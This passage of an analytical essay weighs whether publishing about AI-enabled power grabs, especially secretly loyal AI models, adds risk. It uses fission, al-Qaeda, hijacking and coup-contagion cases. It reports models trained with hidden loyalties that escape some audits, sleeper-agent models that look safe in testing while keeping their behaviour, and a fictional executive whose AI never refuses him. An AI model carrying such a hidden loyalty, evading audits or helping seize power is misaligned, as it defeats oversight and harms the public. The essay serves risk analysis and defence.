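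Legal wording stays useful for longer. Bahrain's clauses were still spreading almost twenty years after it adopted them. But wording alone doesn't get a law passed. Kyrgyz legislators first introduced their version in 2014 and took ten years to pass it. Georgia's parliament passed its law in May 2024, a year after massive protests had forced the withdrawal of an almost identical bill. In Ukraine, according to the Kennan Institute, parliament passed a foreign agents law in January 2014 as part of a package meant to stop that winter's protests. The package spurred the protesters on, and parliament later repealed most of it. Slovakia's government had to drop the "foreign agent" label from its bill after street protests and European Union pressure, according to CIVICUS, but the version that passed in April 2025 kept onerous reporting requirements.

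The Kyrgyz and Georgian cases are especially informative because the politics changed between failure and success, while the text barely did. Glasius and colleagues also found no government that had copied most of another's law. Each combined foreign clauses with local legal traditions.

Technical methods should be easier to reuse in other countries than political ones, because software runs the same way in every country, while a law has to get past judges, protesters and foreign governments in each country that tries it. The same flaw may also be present in many places at once. Forethought warns that if one project's AI systems design most of an army's equipment in a hurry, they may reuse the same software throughout, so a few vulnerabilities would be enough to compromise most of it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train basic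 secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties escape some kinds of audit.

Technical detail also becomes less useful to an attacker over time, because developers replace their models and repair flaws, and auditors who have read about a method can test for it. Even current instructions help with only part of a power grab. Someone who had created a secretly loyal system would still need to get an army or a government to adopt it, which is a political problem that differs from place to place.

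Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plotter has a 0.1 chance of giving an AI system a loyalty to him that nobody detects, and then a 0.1 chance of getting the system into a position where it could seize power for him. His chance of success is 0.01. A recipe that raised the first chance to 0.5 would raise the total to 0.05, an increase of 0.04. If armies had come to rely on AI and the second chance were 0.5, the same recipe would raise the total from 0.05 to 0.25, an increase of 0.20. A technical paper that adds little risk when it appears could therefore add much more a few years later if its method still works, and by then its author can't take it back.

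## The bare idea as the hazard: secret loyalties

Someone could build an AI system that secretly works for them. That is the whole idea of a secret loyalty, and any warning about secret loyalties has to convey it. An author can leave out methods, dates and company names, but readers will still learn that such a system might be possible. If that knowledge is enough to make a reader dangerous, leaving out the details won't remove the hazard.

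### What a secret loyalty is

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Joe Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if it advances its principal's interests and nobody discloses this to its operators, auditors or users. A shorter account of the same work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. The principal could be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the resources and the motive.

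Under this definition, a secret loyalty must be both hidden and intended. If a company publishes a rule that its model should favour the company, the model has a loyalty, but not a secret one. A bias towards its maker that a model picks up by accident doesn't count either, even if users don't know about it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences because their builders design them to escape such oversight.

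Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions. "Activation breadth" is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty operates only when a particular signal appears, while a broad one has the model assess every interaction for a chance to help its principal. "Action space breadth" is the range of things the model may then do, from a single act its builder chose in advance to whatever the model judges would serve the principal best. A bribed clerk who stamps one kind of form when he hears a password is narrow in both respects, while a spy who spends years inside a ministry, watching for openings and improvising, is broad in both.

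In 2025, a Forethought report used the term more strictly, for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue the interests of whoever really controls them. This excluded models that only misbehave in a few preselected ways on rare inputs. The choice of definition affects how feasible secret loyalties seem. Researchers have already built narrow ones, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods could produce the broader kind. A coup would probably need a fairly broad loyalty, since no plotter can foresee every situation the AI systems will face.

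### Five premises

For publication of the bare idea to add to the danger, five things have to be true:

1. Some actor in a position to seize power has not thought of secret loyalties.
2. He would not soon have thought of them unaided.
3. The publication reaches him, directly or through someone who tells him about it.
4. He can supply the missing detail, or get it from somebody or something else.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from the idea as he does.

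The argument that publishing the bare idea is hazardous fails for an actor who already had the idea, would soon have had it, never hears of it or can't use it. Even when publication does make an actor more dangerous, it leaves everyone safer on balance if defenders gain more from it than the actor does.

It is easiest to show that publication reaches potential perpetrators. Kwon and colleagues end with a call to action for AI researchers, developers and governments, and Forethought also addressed its recommendations to developers and governments. Those readers include the executives and officials whom Forethought considers the most likely perpetrators. If someone persuaded a company to guard against its own chief executive, the chief executive would probably hear why.

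### Where the idea came from

It is harder to establish whether such people already had the idea, because anyone with bad intentions who had thought of it would keep quiet. The public record at least shows what they could have read.

The oldest form of secret loyalty is the human spy, a comparison Forethought itself makes. A ruler with an intelligence service needs only to imagine a machine in the spy's place to arrive at the idea of a secretly loyal AI.

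Computer scientists described a software version of secret loyalties decades before modern AI. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), discussed a corrupted compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into code a machine can run. A corrupted one could add a hidden backdoor to other programs and pass the corruption on to later versions of itself, while the code people read looked clean. Forethought's worry that one generation of AI systems could pass a loyalty to the next has the same structure. But Thompson's compiler had no judgment and responded to fixed patterns with fixed actions, so it belongs at the narrow end of both dimensions.

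AI safety researchers came to the idea through their long-standing worry about "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that secret loyalties are new because a person puts the hidden goal there on purpose, anticipating the objection that people have been working on AI with hidden goals for a decade. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this human intent makes secret loyalties more plausible than scheming, because somebody may be making a serious technical effort to install the behaviour and get it past testers, whereas scheming would have to arise without anyone intending it.

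The "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024 showed that developers could deliberately train a crude hidden behaviour into a model. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the field, the behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in testing but kept the behaviour. However, the experiment had no principal in the political sense, and in the example Davidson described, the model sabotaged code for nobody in particular.

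Forethought's April 2025 report connected hidden behaviour to someone who would benefit from it and to a way they could gain state power. In 2026 Kwon and colleagues set out a research programme on this threat that includes building secretly loyal models for study, testing existing defences on them, and finding out whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it.

An engineer who had read Thompson and followed the research on scheming could easily have thought of secret loyalties by 2024, and probably earlier, but a general or a president may never have come across either body of work.

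### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Such a person might have got the idea from the news instead. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and the individual was Musk.

Reports from that month confirm the behaviour. Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that the model frequently consulted Musk's positions, and gave a question about colonising Mars as an example. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching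 for Musk's views* (2025) listed abortion, the First Amendment and immigration among the other topics, and noted that Grok did not look up his views when asked about the best type of mango. The behaviour wasn't uniform, as another user who asked Willison's question saw Grok look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

This was probably not a secret loyalty. Grok displayed the searches to users as part of its reasoning, which is how Willison found them. Its standing instructions didn't mention Musk, and told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and so searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions. xAI was explaining its own product, but Willison had reached the explanation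 first. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues don't claim that anyone planted the behaviour. They report that xAI called it unintended, and use it to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism could look like.

The episode matters more as a source of the idea. AFP and the Associated Press, which quoted Willison, brought the story to people who would never read a research paper. Someone who read that a chatbot checked its owner's opinions before answering could easily wonder what would happen if the owner intended this and kept it secret. If a minister would have got the idea from that story in July 2025, but a colleague had already shown him Forethought's report in April, the report would have given him the idea three months earlier.

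### How much a head start is worth

If an actor would eventually have had the idea himself, publication only gives him a head start, which adds risk only if he could use the idea during that time. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI systems become good enough for a dangerous secret loyalty in 2030. A reader who learns of the idea in 2025 and would otherwise have thought of it in 2029 gains four years but can't use the idea in any of them. A reader who would otherwise have thought of it in 2033 gains three years in which he could use it. If his chance of a successful attempt were 0.002 in each of those years, publication would add about 0.006 to the risk.

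This makes early publication look fairly low-risk. In April 2025 it was so hard to plant a secret loyalty unnoticed that a plotter who learned of the idea then could do little with it except prepare, for example by getting himself or an ally into a job with control over training. He may not have to wait long, though. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a world in which frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks and increasingly automate the development of their successors. The later an idea is first published, the sooner afterwards a plotter could use it.

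### The people who could use it probably have it

The first and fourth premises are in tension. The argument works only if someone who hasn't thought of secret loyalties could create one, but people with the skill to create one have also read about compilers, backdoors and scheming.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, rates the technical capability of states as very high, with few limits on their budgets, and that of insiders as high, because they have legitimate access and know the systems. It rates terrorists as moderately capable, with tight budgets and no inside access. If the skilled groups already have the idea of secret loyalties, publishing it mostly informs people who can't act on it.

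An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a group of 100 people in positions of power, 20 could supply the technical detail, and 18 of those 20 have already thought of secret loyalties. Only 20 of the other 80 have thought of them. Overall, 62 per cent of the group lack the idea and 20 per cent have the skill. Multiplying those figures suggests that about 12 people have the skill but lack the idea, when only two do.

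AI could change this, because an actor may no longer need the skill. In Alex Kastner's story, which the AI Futures Project published, the head of an AI company wonders whether he could give the company's AI systems a secret loyalty. He lacks the expertise and doesn't dare ask his engineers to do it, so he asks the company's AI, which by then runs most of its software research. If AI gave the skill to half of the 80 unskilled people in the earlier example, and they were typical of the 80, another 30 people would lack only the idea, raising the total from two to 32.

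Kastner's executive, however, thinks of secret loyalties by himself, and a capable AI adviser might suggest them to a less imaginative executive, in which case publication would again add little. The idea is most useful to a plotter whose AI will help if asked but won't suggest the plan. Forethought recommends that AI research systems refuse to help insert secret loyalties. If that worked, it would prevent both the suggestion and the help. The systems would have to refuse executives too, and Kastner's executive has access to a model that never refuses him.

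Skilled people do not necessarily have the idea already, because being able to think of something is different from having thought of it. Thompson had spent his career on operating systems and the programs around them, and few people were better placed to invent the corrupted compiler. Yet he wrote in his acknowledgements that he first read of the possibility in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an early operating system. He might eventually have thought of it himself.

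The same is true of busy, ambitious people. The head of an AI company spends most of the week on products, money and rivals, and may never have considered whom the models could be made to obey. The reply is stronger for opportunists than for determined plotters, who look for such ideas. Its strength also depends on how small the missing step is, and by 2026 the step from an openly obedient AI system to a secretly obedient one was very small.

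### What the fission bomb demonstrated

Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of a fission bomb. He suggests that this idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs, because such a developer can work out the details.

The history of the bomb supports this less than it supports his other point, that a demonstration alone can help imitators. Physicists published the discovery of fission at the start of 1939, and scientists in several countries soon saw that it might make a weapon. Germany and Japan had the idea, good physicists and wartime research programmes, but they lacked the enormous industrial effort that the United States made, and neither came close to a bomb.

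After August 1945, other governments knew that a fission bomb worked and that a large state could build one within a few years. They had not learned either fact from the bare idea. This knowledge is extremely useful to a government deciding whether to spend a fortune on a project that might fail, so it mainly raises *c*, the willingness to try.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima, but it had more than the American demonstration to work from. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on details of the plutonium bomb, which were a data hazard, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Because of this spying, the case can't show how quickly Soviet physicists would have succeeded with the idea and the demonstration alone, though they would probably have managed it eventually.

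Intelligence on the Western work had been reaching Moscow since 1941, but the Soviet programme stayed small until Stalin gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima, so espionage doesn't explain the timing of the Soviet commitment. The demonstration that the bomb worked very likely contributed to his decision, though the end of the war also freed money and people.

Publishing the idea of secret loyalties is comparable to publishing the physics of fission in 1939. The narrow examples that researchers have built are more like laboratory experiments than like Hiroshima, because they show that part of the problem can be solved but not that anyone could take over a state this way. A full demonstration may never become public, since nobody would notice a secret loyalty that worked perfectly. Building a fission bomb also required factories, which kept the number of "suitably prepared" developers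 very low for years, whereas a secret loyalty might need only control over an AI workforce that a company had already built for other reasons.

### Whether defenders gain more

Secret loyalties also differ from the fission bomb in a way that favours publication. A bomb destroys a city whether or not the inhabitants have heard of fission, but a secret loyalty works only while nobody finds it, so the plotter is more likely to be caught each time a potential auditor learns what to look for. An army that has never heard of secret loyalties won't ask for an audit before buying robots, but it may refuse to buy without one once it learns of them.

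Knowing the idea also helps auditors decide where to start. Kwon and colleagues argue that because a secret loyalty serves a specific principal, defenders can test how a model behaves when particular people's interests are at stake, an advantage they don't have against goals that emerge by accident. So far the advantage is small. Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), found that audits improved when the auditors knew the principal but still detected little, while monitoring the training data worked reliably.

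A plotter can act on an idea without help, though, while defenders have to work together. They need money, staff, access to the models and often a law. The people under suspicion also make some of the decisions that defenders depend on. A chief executive decides how much access outside auditors get, and a head of state may decide what the army buys. All of this slows defenders down, but the delay matters less if they hear of the idea well before anyone can use it. That is another reason the idea was safer to publish in 2025 than it would be for the first time once AI systems run armies.

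Publishing the idea also attracts people who work out the details. MATS, a research-training programme, offers projects under Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon in which researchers build secretly loyal models and test ways to detect them. Defenders need this work, but some of it could help an attacker. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* said the technology seemed "very dual use", one of the researchers agreed. He suggested building the models and publishing the findings, but not the methods used to build them. He wanted the defences to be mature by the time real attacks became possible, and said he knew no better way to achieve that than artificial tests.

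That arrangement would keep the instructions from most readers, but it couldn't hide the idea, because the researchers have to tell people what they are studying. On the evidence so far, defenders seem likely to gain more than plotters from knowing the idea. Few of the actors who could use a secret loyalty needed to be told about it, whereas armies, legislatures and auditors had little reason to look for one until somebody mentioned it. Plotters could gain more in a country whose ruler reads the warning and whose institutions can't respond.

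### Why nobody can take an idea back

Unlike a technical method, the idea that an AI system could secretly serve one person doesn't depend on any particular model, so no fix will make it obsolete. It is also short enough to remember after one reading and repeat in conversation. Deleting the original paper doesn't remove the idea from readers' memories or from the papers that cite it.

Trying to suppress the idea of secret loyalties could make things worse. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example of a related effect is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans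 were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one.

Publication can't be undone, but an author who holds an idea back can still publish it later if nobody else has done so first. People lose track of where an idea came from much more easily than they lose the idea itself. By the time Thompson gave his lecture, he could no longer find the Air Force document, and he asked readers to send him the reference.

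## Attention as the hazard: known ideas made prominent

People can know an idea for years without acting on it. By late 2026, many of the people who might use a secret loyalty had probably already come across the idea, so the worry about publishing on it again is that they would start to take it seriously. Bostrom counts renewed attention to a public idea as a hazard in its own right, and suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of what it may still lead to.

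### How defenders' worries narrow the search

An adversary usually has more options than he can examine. Bostrom argues that if defenders mostly talk about viral attacks, the adversary may conclude that viruses are more worth investigating than conventional explosives or chemical weapons, even if he already knew about all three.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plotter can think of 50 routes to power, only one of which would work, and has time to study five. If he picks at random, his chance of studying the right one is 5/50, or 0.1. Researchers then publish a list of the ten routes that worry them most. If the right route is on the list and he picks his five at random from it, his chance rises to 5/10, or 0.5, even though he had already thought of every route listed.

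The list helps him only if the researchers choose routes better than chance would. Let *q* be the chance that the list includes the right route. His chance of studying that route is then 0.5 × *q*, which is better than 0.1 only if *q* is above 0.2. Ten routes drawn at random would give a *q* of 0.2. If the researchers choose worse than chance, the list makes him less likely to study the right route.

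The argument fits terrorism better than it fits power grabs. A terrorist group can choose among many weapons and a huge number of targets. A president who wants to stay in office has a fairly short list of things that earlier presidents tried, such as declaring an emergency, promoting loyal generals or rigging an election, and AI adds a few more. A published list therefore saves him less searching. Comparing the options is harder than finding them, because he can't try out a coup to see whether it works. An expert's opinion that one route is likely to succeed might help him more than the list.

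### Reminders, endorsements and norms

A newspaper story about a failed coup abroad may remind a general of an option he had set aside, even if the story doesn't recommend it. In the formula for the chance of harm, the reminder raises *a*, the chance that he considers a route.

When respected researchers rank the most likely routes to power, they vouch that the routes at the top would probably work, even though they publish the ranking as a warning. This can raise *c*, the chance that someone who has considered a route will try it, including for a person who thinks about the subject every day and needs no reminder.

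Prominence can also make a seizure of power seem normal. If armies overthrow several governments within two years and foreign powers do little in response, an officer may expect less shame and punishment, which again raises *c*. Warnings seem unlikely to have this effect, since their authors treat a seizure of power as an outrage. Warnings could still make a seizure seem expected, and a leader who believes his rivals are planning one may act first. But that danger comes from his beliefs about his rivals, not from the prominence of the option.

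Evidence about imitation can help distinguish these effects. If a reminder were enough, a widely reported failure should inspire imitators too. If people wait for proof that something works, only successes should inspire them.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders had noticed chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that anyone could make them from ordinary supplies. He had been reading a book about these weapons and was writing to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The message was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought in Kabul in late 2001. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the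 message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

He did not say which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a warning by William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway.

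Both accounts could be true. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so al-Qaeda wanted such weapons before al-Zawahiri wrote his message. Its leaders may then have learned from the warnings which kind to look into, which would fit the search argument. But al-Zawahiri, a doctor, had very probably heard of germ warfare already. He was also proposing a project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it. The message is therefore better evidence that the warnings worked as an endorsement than that they introduced a new idea.

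The endorsement was misleading. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. Rauf looked for supplies in Europe, but he couldn't get a disease-causing strain of anthrax or vaccines, and he complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, who had a bachelor's degree and had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps, took over the work in Kandahar. Al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory there after the American-led invasion of October 2001, and the Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

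An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies first thought, but there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon. Al-Qaeda found anthrax harder than Cohen and others had made it sound. In the formula, the warnings from Cohen and others seem to have raised *a* and *c* while *s*, the chance of success, stayed very low. That was partly luck, because anthrax is endemic in Afghan cattle and, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article, a microbiologist could have isolated a dangerous strain from infected animals.

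The memo is valuable because it records an adversary reacting to a warning, which almost no other evidence does. But it is a single case, and it is well known because al-Zawahiri wrote down his reasons and al-Qaeda later lost the computer. A group that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have left no record of doing so. A small organisation choosing a weapon is also in a very different position from heads of state or chief executives of AI companies, who already control what they might misuse and can ask their own staff what it can do.

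### Hijackers who copied successes

Hijackings allow a statistical test because there were hundreds of them. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner with a bomb threat, collected $200,000 and parachuted out. Nobody found him, and a series of hijackings for money followed.

Holden tried to measure this kind of imitation in a 1986 study, which Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, call the most detailed up to then. He modelled the rate of hijacking attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972 and tested whether it rose after earlier attempts. He treated hijackers who wanted to go somewhere, often Cuba, separately from those who wanted money.

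| Type of successful hijacking | Further attempts each one generated | Median delay | Share of all attempts of that type due to contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| For transport | 0.75 | 60 days | 53 per cent |
| For extortion | 2 | 44 days | 85 per cent |

Each successful hijacking led to further attempts of the same type. Failed attempts in the United States led to none, and American hijackers did not respond to hijackings abroad, whether those succeeded or failed. This counts against the view that a reminder is enough to prompt attempts, since failed hijackings are reminders too. But news of a failure might also deter people, cancelling out the reminder, and a success like Cooper's may have received more coverage.

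Dugan and colleagues then ran their own test on more than 800 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985, estimating how various conditions affected the time until the next attempt. The next attempt tended to come sooner when the last few had been close together and mostly successful. When the researchers ignored success and looked only at timing, attempts that were close together tended to be followed by a longer wait. Clusters of successes also had no detectable effect on terrorist hijackings, defined as those with political, religious or social demands. Terrorist hijackers are probably more like people who seize states than extortionists are, but there were only 123 cases, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

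Safeguards can interrupt this kind of contagion while the news still circulates. In early 1973, American airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan and colleagues estimate that, with other conditions at typical values, the chance that a hijacking from an American airport would succeed fell from 0.30 to 0.05. If each success inspired two new attempts, as Holden found for extortion, then each success would have led to about 0.6 further successes before the change and 0.1 after it. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different samples, but it shows why a wave of imitation can die out once the imitators start to fail.

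Hijackers could prepare within weeks and needed little more than a ticket and a convincing threat. A power grab takes far longer to prepare, and anyone able to attempt one has much more to lose. The hijackers were also copying a crime that had already succeeded. Neither study measured the effect of a security expert publishing a paper warning that hijacking was possible.

### Do coups inspire other coups?

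Coups involve actors much closer to the ones Forethought worries about. *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis* (Li and Thompson, 1975), the first global test of whether coups spread, applied three statistical models to successful and failed military coups between 1946 and 1970. The first, a Poisson model, assumes that coups happen independently at a steady average rate. The second, a "contagious" Poisson model, can represent coups that come in waves. The third relates the number of coups in one year to the number in the year before. Li and Thompson concluded that earlier coups affected the chance of coups elsewhere.

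Coups can also cluster without any imitation. If they are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a coup in Latin America will be ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if no plotter is influenced by coups abroad. Coups can cluster in time too, because a recession or a shift in superpower policy can unsettle several governments at once. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) pointed out that Li and Thompson had not controlled for regional differences or shared shocks.

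Miller and colleagues used Powell and Thyne's list of coups from 1950 to 2010 to test whether successful coups elsewhere made an attempt in a given country more likely. They allowed for regional differences and changes over time in every model. They then tried every combination of a long list of other choices, because researchers can disagree about almost all of them. These included which features of a country to control for and whether to count coups over the previous one, two, five or ten years. They also defined closeness between countries in seven ways, including shared borders, alliances, trade and a common language. Only 2.1 per cent of the nearly 1.2 million models showed a statistically significant increase in attempts. The average effect was slightly negative for six of the seven definitions of closeness.

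The same method showed that protests do spread across borders. Miller and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the participants. Protesters are numerous, can't easily coordinate and may have no experience of challenging a government, so they learn from a foreign example, whereas senior officers already know how to use force and can talk to one another directly.

Another possibility is that foreign coups encourage plotters and alarm rulers about equally. Miller and colleagues found that after coups in a region, governments there tended to divide their ground forces among more organisations, which makes a coup harder to coordinate. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* describes how earlier results differed by region. Work by James Lutz and Tormod Lunde on Africa found that a coup made others nearby more likely, while Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán found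 the reverse in 106 years of Latin American data. Of these, only the Latin American study accounted for changes over time.

A run of coups in Africa after 2020 reopened the argument over whether coups spread from one country to another. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) attributes six successful coups and three failed ones within twelve months to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. West African officers who had plotted coups said in interviews that they knew about coups elsewhere but did not think them relevant to their own plans.

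Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell disagree, arguing in *Coup Contagion?* (allAfrica, December 2025) that plotters do watch one another but wait until the rewards are clear and they are able to act. Their main example is the Free Officers, who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952. Nobody in the region successfully copied them until 1958, when officers seized power in Iraq. By then Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the Middle East, and coups in Yemen, Libya and Sudan followed between 1962 and 1969. Ben Hammou and Powell think statistical studies miss this delayed imitation because they usually look for it within one to three years.

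That can't be the whole explanation for Miller and colleagues' result, since some of their models counted coups over ten years. But those models estimate the average influence of all successful coups, and an average could easily hide the influence of a few admired ones, such as Nasser's. The allAfrica article emphasises the roles of public support and weak punishment in recent coups. In Benin, where soldiers attempted a coup in December 2025, support for army rule rose from less than 11 per cent in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third. If plotters respond to figures like that, prominence encourages coups by making military rule seem normal.

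### From coups to papers about coups

A successful coup draws far more attention to the idea than a research paper could, because it makes front pages and shows that a coup can work. If Miller and colleagues are right that even successful coups rarely inspire officers abroad, a paper about a coup that has never happened should do so even less often. Ben Hammou and Powell's account is also fairly reassuring, because they argue that plotters respond to visible rewards, and a paper warning about a coup doesn't show them any.

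This reasoning may not apply to AI-enabled coups. Officers may learn little from a foreign coup because they already know how coups work, but nobody knows whether an AI-enabled coup would work. An ambitious minister might therefore learn more from a credible expert who thinks one is feasible than a colonel learns from the latest conventional coup. The studies also estimate average effects across whole countries, so they could not detect a paper that influenced one reader in a thousand, even though one reader in the right job might be enough for a power grab.

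The evidence gives strong reason to worry about the first successful AI-enabled power grab. Like Cooper's hijacking, it would be new and profitable, and it would show that such power grabs are feasible more convincingly than any number of papers could. Safeguards in place by then could matter more than anything researchers had left unpublished.

Attention to an idea also usually fades sooner than knowledge of it. Half of the hijackings that Holden attributed to an earlier successful hijacking for transport came within about two months of it. If interest in a warning fades about that fast, a paper published years before AI systems could carry out a coup will do little to remind people of the idea by the time they can act on it. It may still have persuaded someone to start preparing.

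### How prominent the subject was by late 2026

By late 2026, the subject was easy to find. 80,000 Hours gave extreme power concentration its highest priority rating. Its public profile of the problem described three ways someone might gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup: training the systems to obey one official, giving them secret loyalties, or hacking them. It included an illustration of a secret loyalty passing from one generation of AI systems to the next. News agencies had already carried the story of Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions to a much larger audience in 2025.

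AI companies had also begun to address the danger in public. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Publishing this rule is sensible because outsiders can then hold the company to it. But readers also learn from it that a leading AI company considers such an attempt possible, which gives the idea more authority than most researchers could.

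Later in 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, too dangerous for general release. It restricted access, letting selected companies that run important infrastructure use the model to repair their defences. In the forum debate that followed, one contributor argued that Mythos made some kinds of coup more plausible, because a small group could now disrupt important systems at a critical moment with fewer accomplices. The contributor approved of helping defenders first, but worried that a private company was deciding who could protect themselves. The contributor nonetheless called AI-enabled coups underexplored, and a reader replied that the more people drew attention to the subject the better.

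Most of this discussion took place among people who already followed AI closely. The head of an AI company has almost certainly seen it, while a defence minister in a country with little AI may have seen none of it. Another paper is therefore likely to draw more new attention to these ideas if it reaches the minister than if it reaches the company head.

Let *p* be the chance that someone will think seriously about an AI-enabled power grab this year without reading a new paper, and *r* the chance that the paper would prompt them to. If the two are independent, the paper raises the chance that they will think seriously about it by *r* × (1 − *p*). With an invented *r* of 0.05, the increase is 0.005 for an executive whose *p* is 0.9 and 0.045 for a minister whose *p* is 0.1. But the minister is also much less likely to come across the paper. If the minister's *r* is only 0.005, the increase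 is 0.0045, slightly less than for the executive.

A front-page story about the paper could greatly raise the minister's *r* with no change to the paper itself, so authors who worry about reminding people should think at least as hard about the press release as about the paper's wording. The wording matters more for the executive. He already knows the routes and needs no reminder, but he might learn from a ranking of them, or from a respected engineer's judgment that one of them would work.

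## Harm through what rivals expect of one another

Suppose an executive with no wish to seize power reads a report on AI-enabled power grabs and learns nothing from it. He knows that the head of another company has read it too, and that she knows he has read it. If he comes to think she might act on it, he may try to seize power first. 80,000 Hours calls this a scramble for power. It can start without any new detail, new idea or even a reminder, because a change in what each actor expects of the others is enough to raise *c*, their willingness to try.

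### When holding back depends on trust

Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Both players do best if both hold back, but neither wants to be the only one who does. In the invented payoffs below, an actor who holds back while a rival seizes power gets nothing, because he ends up under the rival's rule. Trying to seize power while the rival holds back has a lower payoff than mutual restraint, because the attempt might fail and would do a lot of damage even if it succeeded.

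| Payoff to the actor | Rival holds back | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 10 | 0 |
| He grabs | 7 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance, in his opinion, that his rival will grab. His expected payoffs are:

holding back = 10 × (1 − *p*)

grabbing = 7 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* = 7 − 3*p*

Holding back is better as long as *p* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If a report raises his *p* from 0.3 to 0.5, his best choice changes, even though he is no more ambitious or capable than before.

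Suppose that audits and shared control of military AI reduce the value of a lone grab from 7 to 4. Grabbing is then worth 4 whatever the rival does, and holding back is better as long as *p* is below 0.6.

| *p* | Holding back | Grabbing | Grabbing, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4.9 | 4 |

An actor who would have grabbed power at 0.5 now holds back. Protecting people who hold back can work equally well. If courts and a loyal army raised the payoff of holding back against a grab from 0 to 2, and the payoff of a lone grab stayed at 7, the threshold would again be 0.6.

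Publicizing safeguards also helps by reassuring rivals. If the actor knows that his rival faces the same audits he does, and that she knows she does, he has reason to lower his *p* as well. A safeguard that nobody has heard of can still stop a grab, but it can't reassure anyone beforehand.

A warning that moved *p* from 0.05 to 0.25 would change nothing in this game, so the danger is greatest among actors who already half distrust one another. The game also leaves out anyone who would rather rule than live in peace. An actor whose payoff from a lone grab was 12 would grab at any value of *p*, so a warning would not change his choice. A determined plotter may well have these preferences, but his rivals' fear of him could still set off the scramble.

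### What everyone knows and what everyone admits

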